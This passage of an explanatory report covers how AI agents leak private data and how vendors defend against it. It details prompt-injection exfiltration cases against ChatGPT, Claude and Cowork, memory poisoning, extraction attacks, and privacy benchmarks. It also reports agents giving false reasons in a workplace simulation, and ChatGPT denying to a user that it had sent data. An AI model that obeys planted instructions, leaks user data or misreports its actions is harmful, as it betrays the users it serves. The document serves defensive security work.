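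OpenAI then restricted the addresses that ChatGPT could open, but Radware got around the restriction with an attack it called ZombieAgent. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the attacker supplied a complete address for each letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order, so it never had to compose an address containing that data.

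Choosing one of *n* links reveals up to log₂ *n* bits, as with the prepared image addresses in the previous section, but an agent that browses can choose many times. If it makes *k* choices, there are *n*ᵏ possible sequences, so the site's log can reveal up to *k* log₂ *n* bits. With 36 links, each choice reveals up to about 5.2 bits, and eight choices can spell an eight-letter surname. One choice between two links is enough to reveal whether Ruth has a particular illness.

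OpenAI's next fix barred ChatGPT from opening links that came from an email unless they met stricter conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the general rule. OpenAI keeps a record of public addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to conversations or accounts. Before the agent fetches anything automatically, the software checks whether the exact address is in that record. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. An address that was public before the conversation, and independently of it, is unlikely to contain the user's data.

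This is an address-provenance rule, which accepts an address based on where it came from. OpenAI preferred it to a list of reputable sites for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first domain can miss the real destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. The rule covers only data in the address, so a page that passes can still contain malicious instructions.

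Anthropic had built a similar rule into Claude's page-fetching tool. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) writes that the rule allowed only exact addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. If a page told Claude to add the user's secrets to an address and open it, the software would block the request even if the page had convinced Claude. But the tool could also open links found in pages it had already fetched.

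In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that this exception was enough to steal data from Claude's memory. The attack, known as the Memory Heist, began when Claude visited a website that Paul controlled. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would probably not have seen them. It then offered links for individual letters, each leading to a page with more links. By following them, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to Paul.

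Anthropic closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow links inside pages it had fetched. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. ZombieAgent had already used the same basic trick, spelling out data through single-letter addresses. Paul's site could also generate new links as Claude went along, which an index of existing pages would have prevented.

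An index doesn't fully stop the leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the owner of a large website probably has enough indexed pages to assign one to every letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Embrace The Red suggests storing a fetched page for a few minutes instead of requesting it again, or barring the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell out data, though an attacker with thousands of indexed pages would be hindered less.

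A cap on the number of pages fetched limits the leak more predictably. With 1,000 usable addresses and a cap of 20 fetches, an attacker could receive at most about 200 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary text. That could still reveal a person's name and employer, but not the contents of a mailbox. The calculation assumes that the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened and in what order.

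The rule also has to cover every product. Embrace The Red found that OpenAI's first version of this protection, added in December 2023, was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a broader check, Safe Url, meant to detect when something the assistant learned in the conversation is about to reach a third party. The check then either asks the user or blocks the request. In Deep Research, it applies to both searches and page visits.

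### An allowed service and the attacker's account

Claude can run code in a sandbox, which by default could reach only a short list of domains. Anthropic labelled this setting "package managers only", after the services from which programs download software components. The list also included api.anthropic.com, which programs use to reach Anthropic's own services. One of these, the Files API, stores files in whichever Anthropic account the request's access key belongs to.

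Johann Rehberger reported the problem in October 2025 in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his security blog, Embrace The Red. The attack began when a user asked Claude to summarise a malicious document. Instructions in the document led Claude to save the user's most recent conversation to a file in the sandbox and upload it with the attacker's key, which placed the file in the attacker's account. A single upload could contain up to 30 megabytes, far more than an attacker could extract through links.

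Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later, it said this had been a mistake and such leaks did count as security flaws. Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's documentation instead advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

The gap was still open when Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same leak in Cowork. The user connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a skill found online, which contained hidden text. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial US social security numbers, to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model,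 but PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a different test.

A third disclosure, in March 2026, involved a Claude chat with no connected apps. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how researchers at Oasis Security used a link that opens Claude with a question already typed in. The link could also contain text that was invisible in the text box but that Claude read once the user pressed Enter. Claude then searched past conversations for sensitive material and sent it out through the Files API. A separate flaw let an attacker place the link behind a Google advert that showed a real claude.com address.

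Anthropic fixed the invisible-text flaw before Oasis published. When Oasis updated its account in May, at least seven months after Rehberger's report, it still described the other two flaws as "currently being addressed". The fix stopped attackers from delivering instructions through invisible text, but instructions in a malicious document could still have used the same upload service.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the failure in Cowork. The company had treated its allowlist as a filter on destinations, and the filter correctly allowed traffic to api.anthropic.com, an approved destination. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach there, including uploads to strangers' accounts.

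Anthropic fixed this by putting a proxy inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's services only if they carry the access token issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use a key supplied by an attacker. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sandbox. The check has to happen inside the machine because once a request from Cowork reaches the servers, it looks like any other customer's. This restriction closely resembles the one Rehberger had proposed.

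### Isolated sandboxes with something in common

A sandbox can leak data even without ordinary internet access. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's code environment to block outbound requests, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the environment could still look up domain names. A lookup normally turns a site's name into a numerical network address, but the name can also contain data, which the internet's naming system passes on to whoever runs that domain.

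The attack began with a prompt that the user pasted into a chat or with a custom version of ChatGPT that someone else had built. In one demonstration, a supposed medical assistant sent out a patient's name and its own assessment of their laboratory results. ChatGPT did not ask for approval, and when the user asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said no. The researchers could also send commands back into the sandbox by the same route. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

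In September, Check Point reported a leak that didn't need internet access. ChatGPT runs code for different users in separate containers, which cannot contact one another directly. OpenAI gave the containers an internal server of software packages so they could install software without internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers could attach notes to items on this server and that any other container could read them, creating what Check Point called a "shared clipboard".

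The victim could encounter the malicious instructions in a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom version of ChatGPT. After that, a single ordinary message from the victim was enough to trigger the attack. While answering it, ChatGPT also collected a hidden task from the package server, carried it out and left the result there. In Check Point's demonstration, an attacker used another ChatGPT account to collect email data from the victim's connected Gmail. No request went to an outside server, so a list of permitted internet domains would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI has since taken the package server out of service.

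A reviewer can learn more by asking for a list of everything a sandbox can reach, including through name lookups and internal services, and then finding out who else can read or write data in those places. Asking only whether the sandbox has internet access would probably not have revealed either flaw.

### A tool that collects memories

Every tool call sends data to the tool's supplier, so a malicious supplier needs no other way to get data out. Gao and colleagues tested how much of a user's stored memory such a supplier could extract despite the separation between users.

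The test agents had a memory store of 200 records, taken from medical consultations in one version and personal conversations in the other. The attack, SPORE, works because the agent uses tool replies as search keys for its memory. The tool first gets the agent to include the retrieved records in its next call. Later replies steer the search towards new subjects. The attack also leaves instructions that restart the extraction when the user makes another request, which gets around the limit on calls per request.

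The researchers tested three conditions. In the first, users used the tool 200 times. In the second, they used it occasionally and then asked unrelated questions in the same session. In the third, they used it only once and then asked 200 everyday questions in new sessions. The table shows the share of medical records that the tool obtained, first from a laboratory agent running GPT-5-mini and then from agents built on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze.

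| Use of the malicious tool | Laboratory agent | Dify | Coze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Occasional, same session continues | 47.0% after 20 uses | 46.5% | 67.5% |
| Once, followed by new sessions | 76.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

Earlier extraction methods adapted to the same setting obtained at most 32.5% of the records with frequent use. The choice of model made only a moderate difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 75.5% and a DeepSeek model lost 69.0%. The number of records retrieved per search mattered more. The laboratory agent lost about 60% of its memory when each search returned two records and 90.5% when it returned six. A developer can reduce the number of records each search returns, though the assistant may then miss something relevant.

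These are serious leaks, but the rates come from small stores and a tool that the user had already connected, so they might not hold for a large memory built up over years. The attack also left visible signs. With frequent use, the laboratory agent answered only 61.5% of users' requests properly, and unexplained errors after a call to a particular tool could alert someone.

Gao and colleagues tested two defences under frequent use. A separate model that screened the tool's replies for malicious instructions reduced extraction from 80.0% to 54.0%. A rule in the system prompt against sending private data reduced it to 32.5%, or 65 of the 200 records. They attribute the remaining leaks to the wording of the attack, which they had automatically tuned to get past safeguards written in ordinary language.

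One paper recommends sorting memories by sensitivity and letting each tool receive only the kinds it needs. A weather tool might receive the user's city but no medical history. The paper did not test this approach, and whether it works would depend on where the software applied the limit. If the medical history is already in the context window, the model can copy it into any argument, including the city field. The software therefore has to withhold the medical history before the model writes the call, or check the finished arguments against a narrow format.

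Tools that require a login create a further risk, because the supplier can link its records of the tool calls to a particular person. For a personal agent, those records can then form a named profile of the user's health and finances.

### Which controls to apply first

It makes sense to remove routes by which data can leave, then restrict those that remain, and only then rely on records of what happened. Lan and colleagues found that defences in the prompt gave limited protection, while domain allowlists and checks on redirects did considerably better. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a colleague's email persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt containing a harmful step. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had little reason to object because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic concluded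 that only limits on files and network access would have prevented this.

**Software can limit each task to the tools it needs.** An assistant that summarises Ruth's inbox needs to read mail, but not to browse, upload files or run code. If those tools are left out, no wording in an email can make the model call them. But Ruth then can't ask the same assistant to check a supplier's website halfway through the summary. She would have to start a separate task without the private mail in its context. Disconnecting accounts she seldom uses is less inconvenient and also reduces what a successful attack can take.

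If Ruth has to keep a tool, she can **fix its destination** outside the model's control. For example, a backup tool can take a file as its only argument and upload it to Ruth's own storage account, which is set in the configuration. An injected instruction then can't redirect the upload. This also blocks legitimate uploads to a new client's portal until Ruth adds the portal herself. It doesn't protect the data if the fixed recipient is malicious, as in SPORE. Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools with fake data first.

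Browsing can't be limited to one fixed destination, so it needs **addresses from trusted sources**. The software can accept addresses that the user typed or that an independent index already contains, and it should check every redirect as well as the first address. It should treat links in mail and fetched pages as untrusted unless they pass the same test. These checks limit browsing considerably, because booking confirmations, parcel tracking and privately shared documents often have unique addresses that no public index contains. Anthropic's fix for the Memory Heist also stops Claude from following a link from a manual's contents page to a chapter, though the user can paste the chapter's address.

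**Allowlists should be tied to the user's own account** when a permitted service has many customers, with the software checking the account as well as the domain, as Cowork's proxy now does. This prevents a user from deliberately working with a second account, such as an employer's, until someone authorises it. A company can enforce this most easily on its own service, where it issues the tokens. The default list in Claude's sandbox included GitHub and other outside services, and Rehberger warned that some of these might allow similar leaks. Leaving a service off the list is safer if the operator can't tell the user's account from a stranger's.

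A sandbox that only adds up Ruth's invoices should have no network access, not even for name lookups or to a shared server that other users' sandboxes can write to. It then couldn't download exchange rates or install a missing component. The operator can reduce that loss by installing common components beforehand or by providing copies on a server that sandboxes can read but not change. Passwords and tokens should stay outside the sandbox, so that programs running in it can't read and upload them.

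**Logging** comes last because it usually reveals a leak only after the data has gone. For each call, a useful log records the tool, the destination, the account, the size of the arguments and the untrusted content the agent had already read. But Anthropic notes that a successful attack may look like a normal, authorised call. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export event records afterwards, though this does not provide live monitoring.

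Alerts should be based on the total data the agent sends out over a whole session. When Lan and colleagues split a secret across several requests, the amount exposed in any one request fell by 73%, and simple filters for sensitive data missed it. Logging alone doesn't block legitimate work, but an alert that pauses the agent can interrupt a long research task that makes many harmless requests. Like web logs, the agent's logs need strict access limits, and they should have a deletion date.

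## Deciding what the agent may tell other people and agents

An assistant that handles email can leak private data in the replies its user wants it to send. If Ruth Hale's assistant is arranging a meeting with a client, it must be allowed to email the client, and restrictions on links and uploads don't stop it from revealing private data in the text of an email. The client may not even need to trick the assistant. If they ask why Ruth is busy on Thursday, the assistant, which has read her calendar, could reveal that she has a hospital appointment.

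Such a leak can be oversharing, where the agent tells an honest recipient more than the task requires, or extraction, where the recipient deliberately tries to get the information by asking, pressing or lying. A reviewer has to test for both, because an agent may refuse suspicious questions and still reveal too much in a friendly email.

### When a disclosure is proper

Ruth's clients should never hear some of the things her doctor needs to know, so the agent can't use a fixed list of secrets to decide what it may say. Most researchers rely instead on contextual integrity, the view that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Helen Nissenbaum introduced the idea in a 2004 article in the *Washington Law Review*.

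The theory describes every flow of information by five parameters. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists them as the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which sharing is allowed, such as the recipient keeping the information confidential. Changing any one parameter can make a proper disclosure improper.

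Suppose Ruth takes medication for epilepsy and has applied for a job at an accounting firm. Her assistant books a check-up and arranges the interview in the same week.

| Parameter | Booking the check-up | Arranging the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth's assistant, acting for her | Ruth's assistant, acting for her |
| Recipient | The clinic | The firm's recruiter |
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
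| Type of information | Her epilepsy medication | Her epilepsy medication |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | For a hiring decision, with no promise of confidence |
| Judgement | Proper, because the doctor needs it to treat her safely | Improper, because the recruiter needs only her contact details and free times |

A filter that looks for medical terms would treat both messages alike and get one wrong. What the assistant may tell the same recipient can also change. If Ruth gets the job and asks her assistant to tell the firm about her epilepsy so that it can adjust her hours, the disclosure becomes proper because she has chosen to make it. If the medication were her sister's, and her sister had told her about it in confidence, Ruth's consent would not be enough.

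Contextual integrity provides questions to ask about sharing information but doesn't specify the norms, and people disagree about them. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label which personal details are appropriate to share for which tasks. The model labeled someone's holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer may need to plan shifts. Interpreting a benchmark's "violation rate" therefore requires knowing who decided what counts as a violation.

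### Oversharing when nobody is attacking

Early tests focused on whether models could recognise private information. ConfAIde (2023) compared models' judgements about privacy with people's, then had models summarise meetings and list action items to test whether they would include a secret in the notes. GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026).

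PrivacyLens, from 2024, turned privacy norms into short stories and then into simulated tasks for an agent. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models leaked private information in over 25% of these interactions, and that they often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it. Asking an assistant whether it would tell a recruiter about an illness is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

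AgentDAM (2025) moved the test to web tasks. It checks whether an agent uses or discloses private details that the task doesn't need, which could include typing an unnecessary fact into a form.

These tests mostly look at one task at a time, whereas a personal agent draws on the same memories for months. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models on many tasks using invented user profiles, each with more than 100 facts. A fact essential to one task could be inappropriate in another. The tasks include applying for a bank loan and writing to a landlord, and *Privacy Collapse* (2026) notes that the benchmark counts medical history as inappropriate in the loan application. *CIMemories* reports violation rates of up to 69% for leading models.

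Small leaks add up under this kind of use. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the benchmark on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and found that after 48 tasks the model had inappropriately leaked about 26% of the facts at least once. An assistant that answers several emails a day would complete that many tasks within weeks.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent benchmark, with 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and a calendar. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an update on a candidate for the hiring manager, and the agent finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes it in the update.

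For every task, the researchers specified which facts certain recipients should not receive. They had a language model judge each fact from three standpoints, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept the fact only if the model found disclosure inappropriate from all three. They also checked each case against a privacy law and made sure the agent could complete the task without the protected facts. They did not show the agents the list of protected facts or the law.

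Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. The table shows seven of them.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
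| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are too high to serve as estimates for everyday use. The researchers reworded the instructions to make leaks more likely, for instance by requesting a briefing that makes sense on its own, though they never asked for protected facts. They then kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, so an agent's ability to complete tasks is almost no guide to how well it protects private facts. Claude Opus 5 also leaked more in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so testing a model alone isn't enough to establish that a product built on it is safe.

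Leaks with the best combination clustered on particular tasks. Five repeated runs produced at least one leak on 46% of tasks. If each run had carried an independent 32.5% risk on every task, that figure would have been about 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). A reviewer who finds a task on which an assistant overshares can therefore expect the assistant to do so again.

Agents protected information that looks secret better than information that is private only in some contexts. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Ruth's assistant could withhold her card number but tell a stranger which week her house will be empty.

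### When someone asks for the reason

Keeping a fact private is harder when the recipient wants an explanation. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divided up work for four employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told colleagues in private messages that they avoided Bob because he had harassed them. One of the two still had to be paired with him, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking anyone who declined a task for "the actual obstacle".

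Agents disclosed much less when they were instructed to keep private matters confidential. With no such instruction, 71% of Alice's and Carol's agents revealed that their user wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 1%. Alice had also confided, in the same kind of private conversation, that she was unprepared for one of the tasks. Agents treated this as ordinary work information, and 16% still disclosed it under the strong instruction.

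Few agents mentioned the harassment itself, but they typically wrote in a channel Bob could read that the pairing was the problem. Before posting, they tended to check only whether the message contained a name or described an incident, and overlooked what a reader could infer from it.

Greater secrecy came with more deception. Under the general instruction, 135 agents tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that Alice was well suited to a task she was unprepared for. The share of agents that did not deceive anyone fell from 38% without a confidentiality instruction to 20% with the general one. Adding a rule against lying to the strong instruction did not reduce false claims. Only 16 of 70 discussions ended with a valid allocation.

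These results come from one invented scenario, which the researchers designed to have no easy solution, so the percentages probably won't apply to other settings. But the difficulty is fairly common, so a user who gives an agent a secret to keep should also tell it what it may say when someone asks, such as a true reason she is happy to share or that she would rather not explain. Twenty-eight of the 135 agents avoided deception, mostly by declining to give a reason.

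### Recipients who set out to extract data

The most direct way to extract private data from an agent is to ask what is in its memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack in which an ordinary user asks an agent to return the records it has just retrieved from a memory that contains other people's earlier requests. A personal agent that several people can message faces the same risk unless its software excludes private memory from the searches it runs for them.

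Most people who want a particular fact from an agent would have to be more persuasive. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) simulates conversations among three agents. One person confides a fact to a second, and a third person's agent then tries to get it from the second person's agent by email or chat. The paper measures "leak velocity", which is 100% if the second person's agent reveals everything in its first action, lower the later each item comes out, and zero if it reveals nothing.

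Plain requests averaged 31.2% across 100 scenarios, although the defending agent had instructions to maintain the highest privacy standards. The figure fell to 16.5% when GPT-4.1 replaced the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the defender. A better attacking model made hardly any difference.

Zhang and Yang then took five scenarios where little data had leaked at first and had a language model study the transcripts and alternate between rewriting the attacker's instructions and the defender's.

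| Attacker's approach | Defender's instructions | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | General care with privacy | 3.4% |
| Claims to have consent and says the matter is urgent | General care with privacy | 76.0% |
| Claims to have consent and says the matter is urgent | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Pretends to be the person concerned and gives consent | Get explicit confirmation from the person concerned | 42.2% |
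| Pretends to be the person concerned and gives consent | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% |

The search did not find a third attack that did substantially better. The final instructions also worked in the 100 other scenarios, where they kept leak velocity below 5%, but some weaker models did not follow them reliably.

The impersonation was crude because the attacker sent the false consent from their own email account, which a person would probably notice. It still worked in three of five attempts in a small trial with a real Outlook mailbox and GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Ordinary software can fix this particular weakness without better judgement by the model, by comparing the sender's address with the one in the user's contacts and refusing to count the message as consent if they differ.

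A year later, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, got past the identity checks. The checks start when the model decides that a message is a request for information. The researchers avoided triggering them by presenting the exchange as joint work on a shared document, or by making the request in one channel and collecting the answer in another. They also asked the agent to clean up a list that mixed true and false statements. The agent wrote nothing private, but it revealed which statements were true by refusing to delete them.

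These approaches obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items despite the identity-checking instructions, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks Zhang and Yang had found. Zhang and Yang's defence evidently worked against the attacks from their own search but gave little protection against others. Shim and colleagues conclude that a model can't reliably guard data when the attacker writes part of the text the model bases its decision on. They propose that software outside the model enforce rules on what can be released.

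### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent can also give away a fact that it never states. If a supplier asks Ruth's assistant for restaurant suggestions and the assistant suggests no steakhouses, the supplier may guess that she is vegetarian. These suggestions alone are weak evidence, because the restaurants might just be popular. If the assistant later orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, and nobody has mentioned food preferences, the supplier has much stronger reason to think so.

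*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that automates this reasoning. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or service provider, who can't see the memory store and sends only ordinary requests. UMPeek forms guesses about the user from the choices the agent makes when a request leaves them open, then picks further tasks to distinguish between competing explanations. It keeps a guess only if later behaviour supports it and nothing contradicts it.

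The researchers scored the guesses by F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of stored facts the attack found, and runs from 0 to 1. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 with at most 16 follow-up requests. The best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100, and the earlier attacks designed to extract stored text recovered almost nothing. In a smaller comparison, a fixed series of about 15 requests scored 0.281, so the choice of questions mattered more than their number.

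The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests, it scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.180 for the next best method. In tests on 25 OpenClaw agents, the first reply always contained a choice that matched the stored preference. These results show that condensing raw conversations into a hidden profile doesn't make the profile private. However, the users were invented, and the researchers tested only for facts they had confirmed were in memory, so the figures don't measure how much of a real person's profile an outsider could reconstruct.

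Defences that examined each reply separately helped only moderately. With 16 follow-ups, the attack still recovered about 65% as much as it did without a defence in one case and 90% in the other. A more effective defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personal data, and withheld the choice if the difference revealed too much. This reduced the average score to 0.187, but it also made the agent worse at personalised tasks. That loss is hard to avoid because the preference that reveals Ruth's diet is also the reason the suggestion suits her.

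A model's output can carry traces of a secret even when it is about something else. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight commercial models were told to keep a number secret while answering harmless-looking requests. By adapting its requests, an attacker recovered a four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of attempts, though two of the eight models resisted the attack when the number was longer.

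More elaborate instructions made this worse. With a one-line instruction, the attacker guessed 5.4% of digits correctly on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no better than chance. With a long confidentiality policy, the attacker guessed 64.3% correctly. But in the workplace simulation, a stronger instruction almost eliminated open disclosure. So an instruction can stop a model from stating information without stopping that information from affecting what it writes. The only dependable remedy is to keep the data out of the model's context window.

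### Selecting the data before the conversation starts

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the personal data that its current task needs. AirGapAgent applies this idea to an assistant that has to answer an outsider's questions. It is meant to counter context hijacking, in which the outsider persuades the agent that it is in a different setting. For example, an agent may share health details with a doctor, so an attacker can get them by convincing the agent that it is talking to one. This makes health details harder to protect than a password, which the agent should never reveal to anyone.

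An ordinary agent decides on its answer from the outsider's question *q*, the user's task *t* and all the user's data *U*:

answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*)

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first, the minimiser *M*, selects the data for the task before the outsider has said anything. The second model conducts the conversation with only that selection:

*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*)

answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*ₘᵢₙ)

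The question *q* doesn't appear in the first formula, so nothing the outsider writes can affect the selection. The outsider may still deceive the second model completely, but that model can reveal only what is in *U*ₘᵢₙ.

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to book a check-up at a named clinic. The minimiser reads her request and her data, and selects her name, phone number, medication and free mornings. The second model receives only those details and writes to the clinic. If someone at the clinic invents an emergency and asks for Ruth's bank details or her clients' names, the second model can't reveal them because it doesn't have them.

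Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 personal details, and on eight tasks, including a doctor's appointment, a job interview and a restaurant booking. In the table, "useful answers" is the share of proper questions that the agent answered correctly, and "data protected" is the share of improper questions that did not get the agent to reveal the private detail. The table covers an easier subset of the details and tasks.

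| Model and design | Useful answers, plain questions | Data protected, plain questions | Useful answers, hijacking | Data protected, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, ordinary agent | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, ordinary agent | 79.6% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

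The two designs protected nearly the same amount of data when asked plain questions. They differed under attack, where a single manipulative question defeated the ordinary agent more than half the time. With Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent's share of useful answers was roughly ten percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's, because the minimiser sometimes left out a detail the task needed.

The models are old, and newer ones might resist these tricks. The case for the design would still hold, because its protection depends much more on what data the second model has received than on how well that model resists manipulation. The figures may overstate Gemini Ultra's performance, because the same model produced the labels that defined which details were appropriate to share. On the full set of details and tasks, with free-form answers instead of multiple choice, AirGapAgent protected 84.2%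 of the data under attack.

The minimiser also needs a precise task. Given only a general area, such as health care or recommendations, it excluded 56.9% of the inappropriate details, compared with 89.6% when it had the full description. So Ruth should ask for "a check-up at this clinic" rather than for help with her health. The test data was also much tidier than a real mailbox. Each detail had its own labelled field, whereas one of Ruth's emails may mention an appointment, a diagnosis and a client's debt in the same paragraph.

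Minimisation doesn't check who the recipient is, so someone who successfully poses as the clinic can obtain everything the minimiser selected for it. The barrier also disappears if the second model can still search the mailbox or the memory store. Passing on a conclusion without the reason behind it would sometimes help. A recruiter needs to know that Ruth is free after ten, but the model arranging the interview doesn't need to know about her morning medication. Judging by UMPeek, a persistent outsider could still learn something from the pattern of free times, but much less than from the calendar.

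The hardest cases are tasks where the agent learns what information is needed only during the conversation. The clinic may have a good reason to ask how much Ruth sleeps or drinks, even though nothing in her request suggested it would. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a general problem with permissions that a user grants in advance, since an agent often discovers what it needs only after seeing intermediate results. Selecting more data at the start would cover more of these needs but would also give an attacker more to steal.

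AirGapAgent passes such questions to the user. If Ruth approves, the software releases that one detail and the conversation continues. This keeps the decision away from the model that the outsider can influence. But Ruth has to judge whether the question is legitimate, and she can't leave the assistant to finish the booking while she is at work.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes another design, for an assistant that fills in forms. A separate supervisor model checks each field on the form, considering who is asking for what and in which setting. It passes only approved fields to the model that fills in the form, and can refer doubtful ones to the user. This design handles unexpected needs better and would interrupt Ruth less often. But whoever wrote the form could influence the supervisor. AirGapAgent's minimiser avoids this risk because it never sees the outsider's words.

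Zhou and Zhang's distinction between information and authority suggests that the assistant can pass on the clinic's reasons for needing to know about Ruth's sleep when it asks Ruth for permission, but can't treat the clinic's message as permission to release the details. Ruth could give permission for low-risk details beforehand, for example by allowing her assistant to answer any lifestyle question from her own doctor's verified address. The assistant would then interrupt her only for other requests.

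## Keeping planted instructions out of memory

AirGapAgent keeps an outsider's words from influencing which data is selected, but the data may already contain text from outsiders. If Ruth's assistant has a memory store, it may have saved an instruction there months ago when it summarised a stranger's email.

### Why a planted memory lasts

Without memory, the theft works only if the attacker's text and the private data are in the context window at the same time. An agent with memory can store the text and act on it in a later conversation. Piet and colleagues describe two stages. First, the agent reads the malicious text once, and some version of it enters the memory store. Later, perhaps after months, the user starts a conversation about money or illness, the software retrieves the entry, and the agent sends what the user has just typed to the attacker.

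The delay helps the attacker, who doesn't have to guess where the valuable data is because the user sets it out when asking for advice. One email can also affect every later session until someone deletes the memory entry it created.

Storing the text also gives it more authority. The agent first reads it in an email, and developers train models to be wary of instructions in emails. The software later retrieves the text and typically places it in the system prompt with the user's other memories, and developers train models to trust the system prompt. A filter that screens incoming mail doesn't check the text again, because it now comes from the agent's own store.

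The theft succeeds only if the software stores the planted instruction, a later session retrieves it, and the agent sends the data. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft.

### Seven commercial cases, 2024 to 2026

Early fixes blocked only the last step of the attack, sending the data out. In May 2024, Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that outside text could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the demonstration of data theft he submitted a month later. The user had ChatGPT's Mac app read a malicious website, and ChatGPT saved an instruction from the site to memory. In every chat after that, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker in the address of an invisible image. This worked because the Mac app lacked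 OpenAI's check on image addresses. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, but websites could still write to memory.

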